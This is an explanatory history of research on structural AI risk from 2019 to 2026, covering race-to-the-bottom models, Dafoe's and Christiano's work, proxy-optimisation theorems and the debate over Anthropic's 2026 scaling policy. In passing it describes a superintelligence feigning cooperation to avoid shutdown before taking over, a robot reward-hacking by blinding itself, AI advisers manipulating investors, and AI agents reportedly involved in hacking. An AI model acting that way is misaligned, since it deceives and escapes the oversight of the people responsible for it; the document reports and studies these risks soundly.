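# How research on structural AI risk developed, 2019 to 2026

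## How AI risk was discussed before 2019

Structural AI risk is the risk that the incentives, competition and institutions around artificial intelligence (AI) will cause harm, even when no system malfunctions and nobody misuses one. Changing the behaviour of a single company, official or engineer would barely reduce it. Researchers began to treat it as a separate subject in 2019, building on several older ideas.

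Suppose five companies are developing the same AI product, and each would like to spend six months testing it for safety. The first to sell will win most of the customers, so one company cuts its tests to five months, another cuts to four, and eventually all five test for only a few weeks. None has gained on the others, and the product that reaches the public is more dangerous than any of them wanted. An investigator looking for someone to blame would find five managers who each made a defensible decision. If one of them were replaced by someone more cautious, her company would lose the market to the other four, whose products would be no safer than before.

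Most people who wrote about AI risk in 2018 asked whether a system had failed or somebody had abused it, so they had no good category for cases that fit neither description. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) described this division into accidents and misuse as the prevailing approach in the field.

### Accidents and misuse

The typical text on accidents came from six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, meant by an accident that a designer has some objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the resulting system does something harmful that the designer did not expect. They sorted accidents by the point at which the design went wrong, and illustrated each kind with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

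- The objective is wrong. The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route (a negative side effect), or it switches off its own vision so that it no longer finds any mess ("reward hacking").
- The objective is right but too expensive to check often. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, and it cannot ask the staff about every object.
- The learning process itself causes harm. The robot experiments by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket, or carries habits from the office onto a factory floor where they are dangerous.

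Reward hacking depends on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something people care about. The mess a cleaning robot sees is a proxy for the mess that exists, and reported crime is a proxy for safety. Later writers on structural risk worried that police forces and companies would improve such measures without achieving the goals those measures represent.

The framework was meant to give engineers problems they could test in experiments, and it did. Its robot examples, though, involve only one designer and one system. Amodei and colleagues came close to a wider view when they noted that avoiding side effects means avoiding negative externalities, the economist's term for harms to people outside a decision. The remedy they suggested was a machine that understands the interests of others. Their five research problems do not include the separate question of why a firm might release the robot before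 fully testing it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the five problems with real cases, paying particular attention to what existing frameworks had left out.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was the standard reference on misuse. The report had 26 authors and grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. It counted as malicious any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. It looked about five years ahead and divided the threats into digital security (automated hacking, or fraudulent messages tailored to each victim), physical security (swarms of small drones) and political security (surveillance and targeted propaganda). The main mechanism it described was that AI reduces the hours of skilled labour an attack requires, so more people can carry it out, more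 often, against more targets. Because these threats involve an attacker, the proposed remedies were better defences, responsible disclosure of weaknesses, and some thought about which research to publish openly.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, explicitly excluded harm from mass unemployment and other indirect effects. It also excluded dangers that arise between actors who mean no harm, such as a race to the bottom on safety or a conflict that escalates out of control because of ever-faster autonomous weapons. Brundage and colleagues called these threats real, important and urgent, but beyond the report's scope. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist and one of the report's 26 authors, would spend the next year working on this gap.

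### The sudden-takeover scenario

People who worried about existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) had a different picture in mind, which they associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the scenario that made the book famous, a project builds a system that is good at AI research. The system improves its own design, the improved version does the next round of research faster, and it soon becomes far more capable than any person or government. Its goals are slightly wrong. While it is weak, it may cooperate so that its developers don't switch it off. Once it is strong enough to overcome all opposition, nobody can correct it.

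Two terms from this discussion, alignment and takeoff, recur throughout the later literature. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Intent alignment is narrower and means that a system is trying to do what its operator wants. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI that is far more capable. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries, but later writers often call a takeoff slow if it lasts years.

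The scenario is a kind of accident because it starts from a design error, and much of the research it inspired was about preventing that error. Amodei and colleagues thought such extreme cases led to needlessly speculative discussion, and preferred to talk about practical problems with existing methods. Both camps, however, located the fault inside a machine. Intent alignment would do little for the five companies above, because a perfectly obedient AI adviser could help each of them release a little earlier.

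Bostrom considered more than the case of a single runaway system. His book has a chapter on multipolar scenarios, in which there are several powerful AI-enabled actors rather than one dominant actor (a unipolar future). A year before the book appeared, he helped write a mathematical model of an AI race.

### Older ideas about harm without a culprit

The oldest source for structural work is *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow's study of disasters in nuclear plants, chemical works and other hazardous industries. Perrow argued that in some systems the parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and are so tightly coupled that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. In such a system, small faults that are harmless alone will eventually combine into a disaster, however careful the operators are. Extra safety devices can make matters worse, because they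 add more parts that interact. The social scientists Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and Todd La Porte, who studied organisations that run hazardous systems with very few serious failures, disputed that such disasters are inevitable. But Perrow had shifted the explanation for accidents from the last person to touch the controls to the way the whole system fits together. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch lists Perrow's book among the forerunners of his approach and identifies the idea of tight coupling in Dafoe's work too.

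#### A model of the race to the bottom

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the story of the competing companies into a short game-theoretic model. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The enmity *e* ranges from 0, where the team does not care which team succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

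Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that shaves a small amount ε off its safety level raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, as opposed to losing to an equally careful rival, is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Those have probability 1/*n*, so the cost is ε/*n*. The two balance at

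*s* = μ/(*en*),

and if μ is at least as large as *en*, every team takes full precautions.

When μ and enmity *e* are both 1, two teams settle at a safety level *s* of 1/2, which means a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams settle at 1/5, which means 80%. Halving the enmity makes the two-team race completely safe. The paper does not calculate the effect of a single careful team, but it follows from the model's rules. If *e* stays at 1 and one of the five teams chooses total safety while the other four stay at 1/5, that team almost never wins, and the chance of disaster remains 80% to within a hundredth of a percentage point.

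Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk rises from one half to two thirds if the two hostile teams each learn their own capability. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. They proposed merging teams, building trust between them and making agreements to leave the equilibrium. These remedies change the conditions of the competition rather than the competitors themselves.

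The percentages depend on the model's assumptions that every team feels the same enmity, that precautions trade off against speed at a fixed rate and that the winner takes everything, so they are not forecasts. Even the direction of some results depends on the setting. Adding competitors makes the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. The model still shows that rational teams can end up close to a disaster that none of them wants.

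#### Moloch and the ascended economy

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made a much broader version of the argument, without mathematics, in *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014). The essay describes multipolar traps, where competitors can get ahead by giving up something else of value. Those who give it up prosper, and the rest copy them or drop out. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but they have lost what they gave up. His examples include arms races, sweatshops and scientific publishing. Alexander uses the name Moloch, a god of child sacrifice he borrowed from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, for whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it hates the results.

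To explain why such traps have not made life far worse, Alexander pointed to several restraints: spare resources, physical limits, people's ability to coordinate, and the fact that some competitions reward serving people. A coffee plantation fighting for survival, for example, still has to please its customers and keep its workers. But if a robot could pick coffee more cheaply, the owner would no longer have a commercial reason to care about the workers. Alexander expected technology to weaken the restraints one after another. His coffee example is a small-scale version of the argument about gradual disempowerment that other researchers made in 2025.

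The essay describes its traps vividly but does not show how often people escape them. Some escapes don't require an agreement among everyone involved. For example, a scientist can praise colleagues who use stricter methods, and a field's standards can rise gradually. Alexander himself hoped for a single superintelligence with human values, powerful enough to end the competition for good, which brought him back to the sudden takeoff and the need to align one machine.

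*Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, describes how an economy might lose its connection with people through a series of sensible business decisions. It starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software. An automated investment fund buys its shares. Finally, the company sells its batteries for use in trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Every step raises profits. In the smallest possible case, a steel company buys only mining robots and a robot company buys only steel, and the two could grow forever without a human customer.

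Alexander himself objected that nobody has a motive to pay for a closed loop of companies. Companies exist to sell to people, or to other companies that do, and the chain of shareholders should also end in human beings. He could imagine a closed loop forming only by accident, or through many layers of companies that each serve the layer below slightly badly. He also doubted that events would go this way, because he expected a laboratory to produce a superintelligence before anyone could automate a whole economy. The post is openly speculative, but it gave later writers a picture of how humans could lose control without a takeover or a malicious actor.

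#### Dafoe's research agenda

These ideas reached an academic research programme in August 2018, when *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) set out questions for a new field. The field would study the institutions and contexts in which people build and use AI, and leave the question of how to build it safely to technical researchers. Dafoe wrote it at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which had also issued the race model.

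Dafoe listed four sources of catastrophic risk. First, surveillance, manipulation and autonomous weapons could make totalitarian rule hard to dislodge. Second, AI could tempt or drag great powers into war. Third, developers could build superhuman systems that are not fully aligned with human values. He thought this much more likely if laboratories and countries were racing, citing Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The fourth source is the closest to later work. Even if humanity escapes the other three, it could suffer "systematic value erosion from competition", in which each actor must repeatedly choose between what it ultimately values and what it needs to do to keep its power and wealth.

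Dafoe understood all four as negative externalities. *Concrete Problems* had used the same economic term, but in Dafoe's account the costs come from many parties developing a technology, and they spill across borders and generations. He therefore argued that the right institutions are plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with the risks. He said that his focus on extreme dangers did not imply that they were probable, and he allowed that transformative AI might arrive gradually or suddenly. His one-sentence account of value erosion does not say how fast the erosion would happen or what might stop it.

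### Main texts from 2019 to 2026

- **February 2019:** Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose a structural perspective on AI risk in the online magazine *Lawfare*.
- **March 2019:** Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, publishes *What Failure Looks Like*.
- **2020:** Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*.
- **March 2021:** Critch publishes *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which includes the story of the "production web".
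- **January 2022:** Sam Clarke publishes *Clarifications about Structural Risk from AI*.
- **March 2023:** Dan Hendrycks publishes *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*.
- **January 2024:** Atoosa Kasirzadeh publishes *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*.
- **January 2025:** Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues publish *Gradual Disempowerment*.
- **January 2026:** Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues publish *Who's in Charge?*, a study of disempowerment in conversations with AI systems.

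## The structural perspective of Zwetsloot and Dafoe

By February 2019 governments had adopted nearly 20 national plans for AI, and many of these plans promised to reduce its risks. Writing in *Lawfare*, which covers law and national security, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe worried that officials would look for those risks in too few places and consider too few remedies. Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Dafoe by then directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford.

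Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that people who ask only about misuse or accidents find just the last step in a chain of causes. Someone who asks about misuse finds the person who abused the technology, and someone who asks about accidents finds the system that behaved in an unintended way. The remedies that occur to them apply to that last step too: ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for whoever was at fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that the chain is often much longer and that governments could intervene earlier in it.

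Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a structural perspective to go alongside the misuse and accident perspectives. This means asking how AI changes the environment in which people make decisions, and how that environment affects what people do with AI. Social scientists use "structure" to mean the circumstances and incentives people act under, as opposed to the agency of particular people.

### The counterfactual test

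The perspectives differ most clearly in what a government would try to change under each. Someone worried about misuse considers how things would go if a malicious individual had different motives or no access to the technology, while someone worried about accidents considers a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. In both cases, the harm becomes much less likely once a single agent behaves differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assumed that in many situations the risk would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently. They compared these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

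In symbols (which Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not use), let *R* be the probability of harm as things stand, and *R*ᵢ the probability if agent *i* behaved better and everyone else responded as they normally would. A risk is structural to the extent that *R*ᵢ is close to *R* for every agent. The result depends on how the others respond. If a careful company's rivals take its customers, the risk comes back, which suggests that it is structural, whereas if they copy its precautions, the risk falls, which suggests that it is not.

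The article does not specify how close the two numbers must be, so the result of the test is a matter of degree. It also does not specify who counts as an agent. A legislature that passes one good safety law is a single agent changing its behaviour, and that change might remove most of the risk. The test therefore makes sense only when applied to the people inside a competition, not to whoever sets its rules.

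### AI's effect on structure

The article's first example, which does not involve AI, is the role of railways in the outbreak of the First World War. The European powers planned to move their armies by rail, on timetables that interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a general war, although most governments were acting defensively and were unsure what the others intended. The trains ran as planned and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. The example also fits the counterfactual test rather poorly, because only a handful of governments could order a mobilisation, and if one of them had held back, the war might have been smaller or might not have happened.

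Nuclear deterrence is a better example. A state deters a nuclear attack by keeping a second-strike capability, meaning enough weapons to retaliate afterward. Submarines are useful for this because they are hard to find. By collecting and processing more data, AI could let a rival track submarines, missiles and command systems that used to be secure. A government that suspects this has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself, because it may lose its weapons by waiting. AI would then have made war more likely even if neither side used it in the fighting. A calmer leader on one side might help a little, but her submarines would be just as exposed, and her rival would know it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said it was not yet clear how plausible this scenario was.

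They saw a similar mechanism in cyber operations. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, states will feel pressure to break into each other's networks early. In the economy, AI could favour big companies and so create monopolies, make it more attractive to replace workers with machines, or make personal data cheaper to collect and sell. To find further cases, an analyst could ask of any new technology:

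- Does it make defensive preparations hard to tell apart from offensive ones?
- Can its dangerous uses spread easily?
- Does it leave rivals more uncertain about each other?
- Does it create trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between a system's safety and its performance?
- Does it make a competition look more like winner-take-all?

The 2013 race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also had as its main elements a winner-take-all prize and a trade-off between safety and performance.

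### Structure's effect on AI

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but Uber's engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

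The counterfactual test works better for a whole class of safety decisions than for a single event. On a strict reading of the test, this crash was not structural, because one engineer with enough authority to keep the brake on could have prevented it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conceded that more or better engineers might have helped, but they wanted to prevent the next crash as well as explain this one. The same career and market pressures would have affected every later safety decision in the unit, and an engineer who won one argument could have lost another.

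Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change these pressures by setting rules and liability that every company knows about, though regulators often lack money and expertise. No common authority can do the same for countries. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, knew that autonomous weapons could cause serious accidents. He thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

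Zwetsloot and Dafoe ended with two recommendations. They wanted more social scientists and historians to join the discussion of AI policy, because many of them study how war, segregation or climate change can come about without anyone necessarily wanting it. Outside economics, few social scientists had yet paid much attention to AI. They also wanted more work on collective norms and institutions, since one company or country acting alone cannot remove a risk of this kind. An agreement on such norms requires a common definition of the problem, a consensus on where to draw the lines, technical means of monitoring them and the political means to punish whoever crosses them, and it may fail even if all of these are in place. To show that states sometimes succeed, they cited the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which lasted until the United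 States withdrew in 2002.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

In 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, used much the same reasoning to explain why it was giving up a promise. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted mostly of conditional commitments, such as introducing stricter safeguards if a model became able to help people make biological weapons. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risk acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment.

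Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which all parties would do better by acting together but none can achieve much alone. The total risk depends on several developers. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In terms of the test, Anthropic believed that pausing alone would not reduce the risk and might even increase it.

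Executives made the same case to journalists. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Shakeel Hashim in an interview for Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company had hoped its original commitments might lead to a treaty or legislation, which had not happened.

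Someone who takes the accident view would read the new policy to find out how well it protects people from Anthropic's own models. Anthropic kept its existing protections, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and promised a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months. But it no longer promises to adopt, on its own, the stronger security that would stop a hostile state from stealing a model, and now only recommends it to the industry as a whole. The same reader would worry about the tests, because Anthropic (2026) admitted when announcing the new version that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are not good enough to show that it is high either.

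Someone who takes the structural view would turn to an appendix about competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all its rivals at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does. The appendix does not commit Anthropic to any delay when the race is close and at least one serious rival is careless, which is unfortunately also when a delay might matter most.

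It is unclear whether a pause by Anthropic alone would leave the risk unchanged. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Its history also suggests that one company can influence the rest. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre Dafoe used to direct, Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with such a framework. They worried that these companies would now cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own promises. They also thought that a real pause would have been a credible warning and could have prompted others to address the collective action problem.

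Williams and Freund still preferred the new policy on balance, because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. A footnote in earlier versions had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. They added that if this is a collective action problem, then by its own logic Anthropic must push harder for regulation than it has.

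Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave a less structural account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), saying that he mainly wanted to correct design flaws. He thought the company could not meet the old commitments' goals for future models in time without stopping development, perhaps for years, and he felt that this distorted its risk assessments. He does not regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, because he finds it implausible that the other developers would slow down too. This is hard to reconcile with the policy he helped write, whose explanation centres on a collective action problem.

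Other critics held the company itself responsible. Anthropic writes throughout the policy that it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone, and Hashim thought "will not" would be more accurate. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, was harsher. She said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Both critics have a point, because a company that blames its competitors for its own decisions benefits from being believed, and each competitor can blame it in the same way. Even if they are all right that stopping alone would achieve little, they would still be producing the risk together.

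Competition has not prevented every pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that the company had stopped part of its training after its AI agents were involved in hacking incidents. A partial stop presumably sets a company back much less than the open-ended halt that the old pledge implied, so the episode does not refute Anthropic's argument. But it suggests that how far acting alone sets a company back depends on how much it gives up and for how long.

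### How Dafoe extended the idea in 2020

Dafoe returned to the idea in a 2020 essay about where research on AI governance could do the most good. He distinguished three ways of picturing the future of AI. In the first, the danger comes from superintelligence, as in Bostrom's book. In the second, an "ecology" of many different AI systems and services, alone or working with people, surpasses what humans could otherwise do. In the third, which is how most economists and policy analysts think of AI, it is a general-purpose technology like steam power or electricity, and even mundane systems could transform markets and armies. Dafoe thought that people who worry about superintelligence tend to think in terms of accidents and misuse, and that structural risks are easier to see if one pictures an ecology of systems or a general-purpose technology.

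Dafoe's main example was the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombing and climate change. It is hard to blame any of these on one careless or malicious person. The 2019 article had explained such outcomes mostly by competition. Dafoe now added that a technology's effects can be diffuse, uncertain and slow to appear, which makes it hard for the people concerned to reach agreements about them, and that existing institutions often cannot manage the disruption.

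Dafoe also connected the idea to existential catastrophe through risk factors, which make a catastrophe more likely without directly causing it. If social media makes citizens of democracies less able to agree on facts, their governments may handle advanced AI worse when it arrives. Working on a risk factor can be as valuable as working on the immediate danger. Dafoe compared this to cancer, where policies that reduce smoking can achieve more than investment in chemotherapy.

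The essay also returned to "value erosion," an idea from his 2018 agenda, and compared the loss of values such as privacy and equality to developers in a race cutting corners on safety. A reader objected that competition often improves safety, as when buyers pay extra for safe cars, and that it causes an undesirable loss of safety only when the harm falls on third parties.

Dafoe replied that he meant the part of safety that does not help anyone to win. If customers reward safe cars, competition will supply them, and the problem lies with whatever safety is left over. He defined competitive pressure as a slope. Let *p* be a developer's probability of winning and *x* its investment in winning, with the rivals' investment held fixed. The pressure is then

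d*p*/d*x*.

The slope is flat if the contest is a lottery or if one side is far ahead, because extra effort makes little difference. It can be steep when the competitors are evenly matched, and then each gives up more of everything else. He did not accept that the harm has to fall on third parties, because a person can rationally accept more danger to herself to keep up in a more intense contest. The slope also helps explain Anthropic's appendix, since a company with a clear lead loses little by delaying and so can promise a delay in advance.

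### A category or a way of looking

By 2022 people were using "structural risk" to mean several different things, including a third kind of risk alongside accidents and misuse. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) tried to clear this up in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, drawing on a talk by Zwetsloot. They wrote that structure is first of all a perspective that one can apply to any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural. It is more useful to ask how important structural causes are for a given risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

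They did allow two loose groupings, which correspond to the two questions of 2019. The first contains AI risks with structural causes. Their examples include the Uber crash and a case in which researchers release a model to build their reputations and someone else uses it to produce misinformation. The second contains harms that do not look like AI risks but that AI helps cause, such as a nuclear war that begins because submarines have become easier to find. Some of these cases also involve malice or incompetence, but others require neither, such as stories in which competent, well-meaning people gradually hand control to AI systems because they would otherwise fall behind.

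The AI researcher David Krueger, Critch's co-author in 2020, wanted to go further and stop dividing risks into accidents and misuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argued that calling a disaster an accident makes it sound unpredictable, which excuses people who should have known better. He also argued that "misuse" implies someone intended the harm, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thought the typical culprit is somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit.

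He preferred the law's finer distinctions, which place oblique intent (the person knew of the side effect), recklessness (the person knew it might happen) and negligence (the person should have known) between intent and pure accident. In a comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's post, he objected to describing the Uber crash as simply an accident. He found it hard to imagine that the engineers did not realise they were making the car less safe. He thought they had decided to put looking good above safety, perhaps telling themselves that their livelihoods left them no choice.

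Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, understood the words differently. He pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes "accidents" and still blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" sounded as if no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but he still feared that people who hear "accident" will conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push them towards less caution. The dispute over Anthropic's "cannot" three years later shows that both worries were justified. A structural explanation can serve as an excuse, and a critic who looks only at the company may be unable to say what its rivals would do.

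Another participant, Steven Byrnes, defended part of the old distinction. He argued that newcomers often assume someone must have intended any catastrophe caused by AI, and that they need a word for an AI system that does what its designers never wanted. But he accepted that some catastrophes would be neither accidents nor misuse by his definitions. For example, two countries might each instruct a powerful AI to win a war, and the two systems might kill everyone in the crossfire.

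Krueger was less careful with "structural" than with "accident". He opened his post by saying the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, and he recommended Clarke and Whittlestone's piece as a primer, although they had warned against claims of that form. He could defend the claim by defining the term. Clarke and Whittlestone accept a definition of structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, provided that writers state it and accept that the category has vague boundaries.

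Clarke later doubted that even this was worthwhile. In reply to Krueger's comment, he wrote that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often a complicated mixture of all three. One could label each risk by the cause mostly responsible for it, but it is unclear what "mostly" means, and he thought the labels only added a confusing abstraction.

This is a good reason to stop sorting risks into three separate categories and estimating the size of each. Researchers can still claim that a particular harm had structural causes, and investigators can check that claim by finding out what the people involved stood to gain or lose, as they did at Uber. Researchers can also still claim that new rules or incentives would reduce a risk more than better behaviour by any one participant. That claim can turn out to be false, and the influence of Anthropic's first policy on other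 companies is evidence against a strong version of it.

Calling a risk structural also remains reasonable if a change in any one actor's behavior would barely reduce it, as long as no one takes the label to mean that the actors are blameless. The five managers who shortened their safety tests each had a defensible reason, but each still chose to shorten them. The label is most useful where there is no obvious malice or incompetence to correct, as with the fear of losing second-strike capability or the gradual handover of control that Paul Christiano described a month after the *Lawfare* article.

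## Slow failure through easily measured goals

In *What failure looks like*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 17 March, Christiano (2019) described two ways AI could go wrong. Part I describes a slow loss of control through the pursuit of goals that are easy to measure. Part II describes systems that try to expand their influence, which can end in a sudden breakdown. In both parts, AI spreads through much of the economy before anything goes badly wrong. Christiano doubted the older picture, in which a catastrophe begins with one powerful system taking its makers by surprise, but he thought a fast enough takeoff would bring events closer to it.

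### The argument of Part I

Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. She can try many messages and keep the ones that work, because she soon learns which ones did. If she wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, no quick result will tell her whether her advice was good. She has to understand the question herself. Christiano builds his argument on this difference:

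1. Trial and error works best for goals that someone can measure quickly. It is better at persuading people than at helping them find out what is true, and better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime.
2. Machine learning widens the gap, because it can search through vastly more strategies than people can. It also strengthens the existing tendency of institutions to pursue whatever they can count.
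3. Institutions try to use this power by giving AI systems proxies for what people care about.
4. As the systems get better at raising the proxies, the proxies come apart from what people wanted.
5. For a while people notice, choose better proxies and ban the worst abuses. Eventually the job becomes too complicated for them, so they use AI for the repairs too, and that AI also learns by trial and error to pursue something measurable.
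6. Human reasoning can no longer compete with these systems, and people's intentions stop deciding where society goes.

Christiano's examples are familiar institutions. Profit is a reasonable proxy for serving customers while good service is the easiest way to earn it. Under much stronger optimisation, companies earn it mostly by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors in these increasingly profitable companies sometimes try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Police forces reduce complaints and make people feel safer by hiding their failures and intimidating anyone who might complain. Legislation that only has to look helpful succeeds by making voters less able to see the problems it was supposed to solve.

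People have always used bad measures, and they have often replaced them. Christiano's argument depends mostly on the claim that this might stop working, and he gives several reasons. People really would be getting richer for a while, and the early symptoms would resemble ordinary corporate lobbying, so intelligent observers could disagree about whether anything was wrong. There might never be a time when most people agreed that something was. A state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. It would also look less prosperous, and looking prosperous is one of the easily measured goals.

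### An illustrative calculation

An invented example shows how a proxy can be useful at first and harmful later. An organisation divides 100 units of effort between a good it measures, *m*, and one it does not measure, *u*. For a police force, *m* might be work that lowers the number of reported crimes, and *u* work that earns the trust of witnesses. The proxy is *m*, but the true value of the work is √(*mu*), so the organisation needs some of both.

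| *m* (the proxy) | *u* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 10 | 30 |
| 99 | 1 | about 9.9 |

As *m* rises from 10 to 50, the proxy and the true value rise together, and a manager who checked the measure during those years would conclude that it worked. After 50 the proxy keeps improving while the true value falls at an increasing rate. Moving one unit of effort from *u* to *m* lowers the true value by about 1.4 at *m* = 90 and by about 4 at *m* = 98. A weak optimiser that stops at 60 does little harm, since the value there is still 49.

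The numbers depend on the assumptions that the two goods compete for the same effort and that neither can replace the other. If the true value were *m* + *u*, shifting effort between them would not change it. Whether a real proxy is worrying therefore depends on what it leaves out and on whether raising it uses resources that those things also need.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

Economists have long studied a similar problem in contracts. An employer cannot write down everything she wants from a worker, so the contract rewards some things and leaves out others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared the designer of a reward function to the writer of such a contract. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when omissions from a reward function cause serious harm.

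In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, such as income, health or free time, and more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all grow forever, and each has a minimum below which it cannot fall. The person can act only through a robot, and can describe only *J* of the *L* attributes to it (*J* < *L*). The robot keeps raising a proxy that depends only on those *J* attributes, and the proxy either reaches its maximum or grows without limit.

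The main theorem is that optimising the proxy will then eventually push the person's utility below any given level, however low, if at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every choice of *J* attributes and every proxy that increases continuously with them, provided that, for any level of utility, the possible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this condition means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The condition is also necessary, so the guarantee fails without it.

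The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among all possible states at least as good as the chosen level. From there, the robot can still take a little away from an unmentioned attribute and use the freed resources to raise a measured one. That raises the proxy score, so the robot's highest-scoring states must be worse than the chosen level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and quality into the proxy, because well-being is extremely hard to measure. True value rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it started. The same eventually happens with any other pair.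 A simple calculation gives a sense of the loss. The best possible site scores 5 on each attribute, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, a system that maximizes revenue plus quality ends with about 7.1 on each of those and zero on the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

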